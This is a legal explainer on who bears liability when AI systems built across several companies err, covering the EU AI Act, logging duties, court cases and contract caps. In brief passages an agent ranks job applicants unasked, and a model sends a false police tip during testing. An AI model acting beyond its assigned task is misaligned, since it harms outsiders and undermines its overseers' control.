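Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. "Provider" therefore covers both the company that trained a model and the integrator that built a product on it, with different duties for each. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. Future of Life Institute's *Article 25*, an annotated copy of the law, sets out these definitions.

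| Company (invented example) | Likely role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Developer B | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| Integrator | Provider of the AI system, if it sells the assistant under its own name |
| Platform | Supplier of a component or service |
| Insurer | Deployer, or provider if it had the assistant built and runs it under its own name |

The platform holds most of the evidence in the suitcase case, but its role is the least clearly defined of the four.

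Most of the duties that matter here apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The provider of an Annex III system can still classify it as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a decision. This exception may be narrower than many providers expect, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

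### How another company becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes over the provider's obligations for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

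A contract can allocate the duties differently after a rebranding, but the article, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 25*, does not provide this option in the other two cases.

Suppose the invented insurer's personnel department starts using the claims assistant to rank job applicants. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the insurer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must carry out a conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements. The integrator is no longer the provider of that system.

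*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a similar case. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, published the paper in June. A company licenses a general chat system and writes a prompt template for turning a job description and a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist. The company becomes a provider because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it has changed nothing inside the system.

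Many real cases will be less clear. In another of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its employees a general assistant. Personnel staff rank candidates themselves but ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. University teachers might similarly use it to write sample solutions, then mark exams by hand against them. If such uses count, an employer could become a provider because of a few employees' prompts, even though no manager decided to deploy a recruiting tool. If they don't, an employer could avoid the duties by using informal prompts to get much the same result as a formal tool would give. CERRE asks for guidance on which uses count.

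A substantial modification has its own definition. A change to a system after its release is substantial if

the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it, **and** it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that was assessed.

The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if the original provider made the change. By analogy with the EU's general guide to product rules, the provider would not have to repeat tests on parts the change doesn't affect.

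### Rewriting the system prompt

A new system prompt can be a substantial modification. CERRE, a think tank, lists revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that may alter a system's risks, along with new tools and new data sources. Its reading isn't law, but it fits the definition of substantial modification, which refers to a change to the system and doesn't require new code or training.

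Suppose the invented integrator sells a recruiting version of its assistant that has passed its assessment. Rewording the greeting would not change anyone's duties. Adding "prefer candidates with unbroken employment" probably would, because it would lower the ranking of parents and carers, and the assessment would have covered how the system treats different groups. The insurer would become the provider if it added that line, and the integrator would need a new assessment if it did so.

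Changing a setting raises the same problem. In one of CERRE's variants, a personnel department uses the vendor's controls to adjust the weights for ranking candidates and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The risks may change even though the code and the training data stay the same. A router's threshold is a similar control. The vendor can argue that it foresaw such adjustments when it built the controls, but this argument is much stronger if the assessment specified a permitted range and tested both ends.

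The definition is hardest to apply to an edit that looks harmless, such as Anthropic's instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short. Claude Code is not high-risk, but the provider of a high-risk system could easily make the same kind of edit. The legal test depends partly on the edit's effects, so a provider that doesn't measure them can't know whether it needs a new assessment.

### Swapping the model behind a router

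CERRE also considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model in a high-risk recruiting system with a newer version, significantly changing the system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the initial assessment anticipated.

An integrator that uses a router can prepare for this by naming every model in the pool and testing the system with each. The assessed design would then include routing between A-Large and B-Large, and fallback from one to the other. This requires more testing, because the invented template has 32 possible versions, which makes 64 combinations with two models and 96 with three. CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice, because it determines how much work later changes will cause and for whom.

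A pool that changes automatically, like Microsoft's default pool, is harder to defend because an unassessed model could start answering. If it were enough for the integrator to write "we will update the models from time to time" in its assessment, every provider would do so and the rule would mean very little.

It is also unclear who has modified the system when a developer points an old model name at new weights, as DeepSeek did in September 2026. Read literally, Article 25 applies to any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, so the developer could become the provider of recruiting tools it doesn't know exist. A more natural reading is that the integrator remains the provider and should have requested a dated version of the model. CERRE raises the general question of how changes to a model affect the high-risk systems built on it, but doesn't answer it.

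### Adding an agent

Adding an agent will often be a substantial modification, because it usually brings new functions. CERRE says that adding external tools or agent scaffolding (the code that lets a model plan and act over several steps) can affect compliance. In its main recruiting example, a retailer extends a screening system to internal promotions, gives it attendance data and adds a feature that judges candidates' videos. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification.

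An agent can also take up a high-risk task that nobody gave it. Suppose the insurer asks a general-purpose agent to "prepare for Monday's hiring meeting", and the agent ranks the applicants without being asked. Article 25 depends on someone having changed the system's purpose, and CERRE concludes that it is "not well-suited" to purposes that emerge from a system's own behaviour. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification may narrow this gap. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they extend to interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so a company could not avoid the classification simply by splitting the job among several agents. But the draft addresses whether a system is high-risk, while CERRE also asks who should be responsible for it.

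CERRE gives the example of a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to recommend anaesthetic doses, and System C uses it to set the threshold for raising an alarm on the ward. System D allocates beds, partly on C's output. System A's vendor recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan approved in its assessment, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C were tested on the old scores, so C may now miss patients whose condition is getting worse, even though nobody has changed C.

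This is the legal version of the problem in the medical-claims example, where the changes to the template and the model were each nearly harmless alone but interacted. The Act compares each system with its own earlier assessment. If no single system has changed enough to meet the definition, it is unclear whether the combination does, and CERRE leaves the question of who is responsible to future guidance.

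### What guidance exists

The Commission must write guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, as Future of Life Institute's *Article 96* sets out. In June 2026, CERRE still described these guidelines as forthcoming. The draft guidelines on high-risk classification were open for comment until 23 July.

CERRE wants the guidelines to include criteria, a catalogue of technical changes, and examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial. It recommends that routine updates normally stay outside the rule, because a company that fears a new assessment may put off improving its product. It also suggests that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, could consider periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. For example, if ten prompt edits each lowered a recruiting system's accuracy by half a percentage point, the total drop would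 be five points, even though no single edit would stand out.

Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, and companies like these would benefit from a generous exemption for routine updates. CERRE's concern is still reasonable. But all three changes that harmed Claude Code in spring 2026 would have looked routine at the time, so an exemption should depend on a change's measured effect as well as its type. The periodic check therefore seems to be the more important half of the proposal.

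### Can prompting make a company a model provider?

A company that modifies a general-purpose model, for example by training it further, may become the provider of a new model. The Act doesn't specify how large the modification must be. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Commission tried to fill this gap with guidelines in 2025. Under the guidelines, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the threshold is about one third as much computation as the original training used.

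Writing a system prompt (however elaborate), choosing a model, adding documents and connecting tools involve no training, so they all score zero on this measure. Prompting alone can make a company the provider of a high-risk system, as the recruiting template shows, but it is very unlikely to make the company the provider of a model.

That division is sensible, because a company that only writes prompts cannot document how the model was trained. But computation is a poor measure of how far a product's behaviour has moved from what the model's developer tested, since a short prompt can change behaviour more than a long training run. Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Whether it crossed the threshold would depend on how much computation it used compared with Moonshot, not on how differently the two models write code.

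Another exception covers a company that modifies a model purely for internal use. It doesn't apply if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, or if the model is in the Act's systemic-risk category. CERRE points out that a back-office model can gradually become essential to a service for customers. An insurer that heavily retrained a model to sort its post could lose the exception once customers' claims depended on the sorting.

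### What suppliers have to tell the provider

Article 53 covers what the provider of a general-purpose model must tell the companies that build on it. Article 25 adds more specific duties for high-risk systems, and a 2026 amendment spelled out some of those duties.

When another company takes over as provider, the original provider has to cooperate closely with it. Where relevant, this includes handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. In the job-applicant variant, if the integrator knew that its formatting step could cut conditions from an answer, it would have to tell the insurer. The article also protects trade secrets, and CERRE notes that nobody has yet explained how this protection fits with the duty to cooperate.

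The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. One sentence in the integrator's terms might therefore leave the insurer with a provider's obligations and none of the documents. That sentence would not necessarily keep the integrator's own system from being classified as high-risk, though. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, under the Commission's draft guidelines a provider can't avoid high-risk status merely by stating that it excludes high-risk uses.

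A separate rule applies to suppliers such as the platform and Developer B. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers cannot opt out of this rule by forbidding high-risk uses, and CERRE considers it unclear whether a company that has opted out of the cooperation duties could still owe help as a supplier.

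Free and open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement, but general-purpose models are not, even when they are open-source. A company that builds a recruiting tool on Kimi K2.5 would therefore need an agreement with Moonshot, the model's developer, even though anyone can download the model. A developer probably could not negotiate with every company that downloads its weights, so standard terms seem likely. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for tools, services and components.

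The amendment also allows fines for breaches of the cooperation and written-agreement duties (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For an integrator that needs the platform's logs, the supplier's risk of a fine may be more useful than a contract clause.

CERRE finds that the Act does not directly require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider, and that it contains little on how suppliers and customers should inform each other of changes. The written agreement could fill this gap by requiring notice of every new model, prompt or search setting.

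### What the logs must contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let deployers monitor the system in use.

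The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system checked, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that the law doesn't prescribe a format or particular fields for any other high-risk system.

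A provider therefore has to infer what the logs must contain from the purposes they serve. There is a good argument that they must include the versions of the model and the system prompt, because nobody could detect a modification from the logs without them. The argument for keeping retrieved passages is nearly as good, because an outdated document is an obvious source of risk. The argument is weaker for keeping the complete text of every prompt, and weaker still for a router's scores and threshold. A company could probably comply with Article 12 and still be unable to reconstruct a particular answer as the invented record for 14 April allows.

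Article 12 also doesn't mention protection against tampering. Help Net Security gives the example of a regulator who asks, six months later, for proof that nobody has altered a log. Ordinary application logging may not provide that proof. A hash chain with an outside witness would help, but the text of Article 12 doesn't require one.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that when people and AI systems work together, even a good technical log is insufficient for compliance. Inputs, outputs, tool calls and version numbers don't show whether a person understood their role, exercised real oversight or corrected a misunderstanding. The wording of Article 12 allows this reading but doesn't require it. Recording what people did is still good practice, because the hypothetical health system in which clinicians approve an assistant's drafts could not investigate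 its late follow-ups without records of the clinicians' actions.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions subject to governance rules under EU financial services law keep the logs with the documents those rules require.

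Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. Even if the claims assistant were high-risk, the platform would control most of the record, and if it is only a supplier, neither article requires it to keep anything. Developer B could keep deleting its copy after 30 days. To get six months of complete logs, the integrator would have to require them in its written agreement with each supplier.

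Six months is also a short time to keep logs for a legal dispute. Logs from 14 April could be deleted on 14 October. They would still exist if a customer complained on 1 June, but not if the customer sued the following January, unless somebody had preserved them.

Article 26 gives deployers other duties that would have mattered in the suitcase case. A deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must also ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act defines input data broadly enough to include a document the system fetches and bases its answer on. If the assistant were high-risk, leaving last year's policy in the document store would probably breach the duty on input data, regardless of what the platform's search should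 have done.

### Standards and dates

Technical standards could settle what a sufficient log contains. If a company follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, the law presumes that it complies with the corresponding requirement. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. By then one standard, on quality management, had been published and the rest were still in development, so companies had no harmonised standard for logging.

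The delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 25 and the logging duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, such as recruiting tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, so the developer of such a model already has duties under the Act. A company that turns the model into a recruiting tool does not have to log what the tool does until December 2027.

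The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The exemption for existing systems gives companies a reason to launch early and describe later changes as minor. A regulator could check such descriptions against a dated history of prompts, models and settings.

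The amendment also divides supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office alone supervises systems whose model and product come from the same company or group, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and some financial institutions. It can order a company to explain its system and to preserve all the data needed for an investigation, and it can appoint outside auditors. National authorities would normally supervise a recruiting version of the claims assistant, because Developer B trained the model and the integrator built the product. The new power to order data preservation therefore applies mainly where one company already holds most of the records, although it would be at least as useful where four companies each hold some of them.

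### Why the claims assistant falls outside both laws

Travel insurance claims are not on the AI Act's high-risk list. If the assistant handles only these claims, Article 12 does not require the integrator to build in logging, and the Act does not require anyone to keep the records for six months. The insurer can still ask for the same terms in its contract, using the Act's requirements as a starting point.

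The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It also has rules on component makers, later modifications, disclosure of evidence and presumptions of defect, which are the points where the suitcase customer is weakest.

But the customer lost only €400 of insurance money. The suitcase was already damaged when the assistant answered, so the software didn't cause that damage. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses like this one. The result could be different if the same kind of fault injured someone, for instance if a hospital's assistant fetched last year's dosing guide and a patient received too much of a drug.

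The customer is left with only the insurance policy itself, under which the deadline was still 18 days away on 14 April. National contract and insurance law determines whether the insurer can rely on a deadline that its own assistant misstated, and the answer doesn't depend on which company's component was at fault.

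## What have courts and lawmakers elsewhere decided?

In a dispute much like the one over the suitcase, a Canadian tribunal held the company that deployed the chatbot liable. In two prominent American cases involving companies further up the chain, judges have ruled only that claims may go ahead. At that stage a US judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so these rulings don't establish what happened.

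### Does a company answer for its chatbot's words?

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought return flights between Vancouver and Toronto, applied within a week, and spent months asking for the reduction. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

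In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care and negligently made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded them C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

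Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another, so the link to the correct page did not help the airline.

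The invented insurer is in a similar position. It had the correct policy, its assistant contradicted that policy, and the customer acted on the assistant's answer. Moffatt bought tickets in reliance on the answer he was given, while the suitcase customer gave up a claim. In both cases, damages aim to put the person where they would have been without the false statement, which for the suitcase customer means €400.

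Rivers needed almost no technical evidence to decide the case. Air Canada did not explain what kind of software its chatbot was, and Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably much simpler than the claims assistant, but Rivers's reasoning does not depend on that.

The airline produced no figures for the bereavement fare, so Rivers assumed they would not have helped its case and accepted Moffatt's figures. Its defence based on the contract terms also failed because it didn't supply them. If a company can't produce its assistant's logs, a court or tribunal may likewise infer that they would not have helped its case.

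But the airline lost because it had not taken reasonable care, so a more careful company could win. The insurer in the example had left last year's policy in the store. If it had removed old policies, tested its assistant with dated questions and kept the results, it would have had evidence of reasonable care to show a tribunal.

*Moffatt* is also a minor precedent. The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners LLP. Hedley (2024), in a message to a private-law mailing list, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "rather superficially". The criticism is fair because Air Canada barely argued its main point. Air Canada was the only defendant, so the tribunal gave no guidance on whether a deployer can recover its loss from whoever built the chatbot.

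### Can a software supplier be its customers' agent?

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was turned down for all of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

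Three US laws against discrimination at work define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that a supplier can be such an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software took part in hiring decisions instead of applying each employer's criteria "in a rote way".

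Lin distinguished this from ordinary office software. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections is the employer's agent.

At the hearing, Lin asked about a supplier that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if suppliers could not be liable as agents, nobody would be liable in such a case. Lin therefore looked at the job a company had taken on, whether a person or a program did it.

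Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever its purpose. Chang's September 2026 essay *Algorithm as Agent* reports that Lin later gave preliminary approval, in May 2025, for a nationwide group of older applicants to sue together over age discrimination. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

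In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's employment law as well. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed because California law makes an agent directly liable for its own regulated activities, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

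One difficulty with the agency theory is that an agent normally works under somebody's control, but an employer can't see how Workday's software reaches its decisions. Chang replies that an employer needs only the right to control its agent, even if it rarely uses that right. Employers can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. Chang also argues that the withdrawal of federal guidance on AI in hiring need not defeat the theory, because it rests on the wording of the statutes and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent".

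Chang's reply works well for a company that the employer hired directly, but it is less convincing further along the chain. In the variant where the invented insurer uses its assistant to rank job applicants, the insurer has delegated screening to the integrator's product. B-Large compares the CVs, so it takes part in the decision in a way that a spreadsheet doesn't. But the insurer has no contract with Developer B that it could end, and it may not know which model answered. A router is also hard to classify. One that splits traffic at random resembles the email provider, but the comparison is weaker if the router's choice of model affects who gets an interview. *Mobley* has not settled any of these questions.

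The theory also depends on the words "any agent" in discrimination law, so it would not automatically carry over to insurance claims.

In May 2026, a magistrate judge in the same case refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. Other companies may now be tempted to run their tests through their lawyers. A deployer that wants a supplier's test results would do better to secure access to them in the contract than to rely on getting them in a lawsuit.

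### Can a technology supplier be sued over another company's product?

Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. The founders had developed language models at Google before starting the company, and in August 2024 Google rehired them and licensed the company's model.

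Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) nevertheless allowed the claims against it to proceed on two theories. The first treats Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, such a company is liable in either of two situations:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
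- The company substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

Garcia alleged that Google employees first built the underlying model at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud computing and specialised chips. But the court said Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public.

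The second theory is that Google aided and abetted the wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance with it. Carelessness or routine business services are not enough. Garcia pointed to research by Google employees into the dangers of its models, and to services that Google had allegedly tailored to Character Technologies' needs. The court found both allegations sufficient at that stage.

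A Google spokesperson said the company "did not create, design, or manage" Character.AI's app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the lawsuit but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Unless the case is reopened, no judge or jury will decide in it whether Google's denial is true. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported that the agreement in principle covered several families' cases.

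The settlement also left open how much a chatbot's behavior depends on the instructions its users write. Users of the app can create a character by typing a name, a description and a definition, much as HubSpot's customers fill in a prompt template. Garcia's complaint alleged that these characters still depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. A trial might have tested that claim by running the same model with and without the user's text.

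If other courts adopt the same reasoning, a developer's risk would depend on how closely it works with the integrator. Developer B sells the same model to everyone through an API, so it appears to provide a routine service. If its engineers had helped write the claims template and tune the model for it, Developer B would look more like Google as Garcia described it. That added risk could discourage developers from helping customers find faults. The effect is probably modest, because the court cited an earlier case in which a company that had designed car seats jointly with the carmaker had not substantially participated in integrating them. As in the EU, such a claim is unlikely to be tested by a case like the suitcase customer's, where the loss is purely financial.

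Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A family that wins a judgment against an insolvent company may collect little of it, so it matters whether the family can also sue a supplier.

### Statutes, a draft bill and a voluntary framework

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute applies equally to developers, integrators and deployers. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If California law governed the suitcase case, the integrator could no longer claim that the assistant had chosen the words by itself. It could still argue that the platform's search had supplied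 the wrong policy, but it would need the trace to prove that.

SB 53, another California law, applies to developers of the most advanced models. The largest of them must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking this law with GPT-5.3-Codex. It alleged that OpenAI had released a model with "High" cybersecurity capability without the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework promised. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Users later found an older model answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex, but the complaint was not about that rerouting.

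The accusation is unproven, and only the attorney general can bring a case. But it shows how such a law can make a company's voluntary promises enforceable, and how much enforcement then depends on their wording. A similar law could require developers to publish and follow their rules for fallback and prompt changes. SB 53 does not require this, and it gives the customer of a claims assistant no right to compensation.

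As first passed, Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, divided duties between developers and deployers. It required both to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including those about jobs and insurance. Developers had to give deployers documentation about a system's uses, limits and risks. Deployers had to assess the system's impact, tell people about its use, and offer a way to appeal adverse decisions. Legislators then postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 while they argued over a rewrite, so the 2024 text shows how they first planned to divide these duties but is a less reliable guide to what companies must do now.

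Like the EU's division of roles, the idea works best with one developer and one deployer, but the hypothetical chain has two companies between them.

The SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft that has not become law, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Such a rule would fit the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because Anthropic's model acted on an outsider during Anthropic's own testing. The rule would be harder to apply to the suitcase example, because B-Large repeated a deadline from a document that another company had supplied. Someone would have to decide whether that was the model's unintended action or the system's.

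In January 2026, Singapore's government published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Under it, organisations that deploy agents should limit what the agents can do, keep named people accountable, and set out responsibilities both among their own staff and with outside suppliers. According to the framework, model developers, agent providers and tool providers may all be involved. It creates no right to sue, but a deployer could use it as a checklist when negotiating a contract.

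### Machine output as evidence

The suitcase customer would have little trouble proving in a US court what the assistant wrote. They could testify that a screenshot shows what they saw. They would be offering the sentence as a false statement by the insurer, so nobody would need to know which model produced it.

A company that offers a machine's output as correct has a harder task. Suppose the invented insurer's assistant concludes from a photograph that the crack in the suitcase is several years old, and the insurer wants to use that conclusion in federal court. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to show that an item is what the party claims it is. For the output of a process or system, the party can describe the process and show that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902 lets a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying.

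If the log doesn't show whether A-Large or B-Large examined the photograph, the insurer can't say which process it is describing. Tests showing that A-Large is right 95% of the time would be irrelevant if B-Large had answered. Without the prompt, the insurer also couldn't show that the model could have reached a different conclusion, since the template might have included an instruction to presume that cracks are old.

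The insurer could instead rely on tests of the whole system, including the router. If the assistant had judged 190 of 200 photographs correctly, that would be evidence about the process even if no one knew which model produced each answer. But the insurer would have to show that the system was set up the same way on the day of the disputed answer, and an unrecorded prompt edit or a change to the pool of models would undermine that.

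A proposed Rule 707 would make the test stricter. It would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness and the same evidence from a witness would count as expert testimony. The evidence would then have to meet the standard for experts, which requires sufficient facts or data, reliable principles and methods, and a reliable application of those methods to the case. A judge could hardly assess that application without knowing the model and the prompt.

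The federal courts' rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force and, on the normal timetable, could not take effect before December 2027, because the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court must approve it and Congress must have time to object. It also would not apply to the customer's screenshot, because the customer isn't relying on the assistant's expertise.

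### How contracts move the loss

Between companies, the contract often matters more than any of these cases. Suppliers of business software commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous 12 months, and AI developers have used similar terms. A developer may also promise to cover certain losses, called an indemnity, but this usually protects customers against copyright claims, not wrong answers. In return, the customer often has to indemnify the developer against claims arising from the customer's own application.

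Such caps can mean that companies don't pay in proportion to their fault. Suppose the outdated policy led 500 of the invented insurer's customers to give up claims of €400 each, and the insurer pays them all, a total of €200,000. As before, the companies agree that the insurer is 30% at fault, the platform 50% and the integrator 20%. The insurer's only contract is with the integrator, which is liable for its suppliers' faults up to a year's fees of €90,000. The integrator's contract with the platform has a cap of €30,000.

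| Who bears the €200,000 (invented example) | By share of fault | After the caps |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | €60,000 | €110,000 |
| Integrator | €40,000 | €60,000 |
| Platform | €100,000 | €30,000 |

The insurer can claim €140,000 from the integrator for the other companies' faults but receives only €90,000. The integrator then recovers €30,000 from the platform. The platform therefore pays 15% of the loss despite having half the fault, and adding a date filter might cost it more than that. The integrator bears the difference between the two payments because it promised the insurer more than the platform had promised it. It could close that gap by negotiating matching caps, but if it lowered its own cap to €30,000, the insurer would bear €170,000.

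Platforms have a reasonable case for low liability caps, since they may earn a fraction of a cent from each request and can't price in every possible use of an answer. A sensible compromise would be a higher cap for specific failures within the platform's control, such as changing a model without notice or failing to keep the agreed logs. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce caps in some circumstances, including deliberate wrongdoing.

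Audit rights determine whether a deployer can use even a capped claim. Many suppliers offer customers an outside firm's report on their security controls. Such a report might confirm that the platform restricts access to its logs, but it wouldn't show which policy the search fetched on 14 April. To make its claim, the insurer needs a right to obtain the trace of a disputed request from the integrator, and the integrator needs the same right against the platform. If the insurer has to prove the platform's fault and the platform can withhold the evidence, the platform may end up paying nothing, whatever the cap.

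None of these caps binds the customer with the suitcase, who never signed the contracts between the companies. The insurer might put a disclaimer in its own terms, such as a warning that the assistant can make mistakes. *Moffatt* doesn't settle whether a disclaimer like that would protect the insurer, because Air Canada never produced the terms it relied on.
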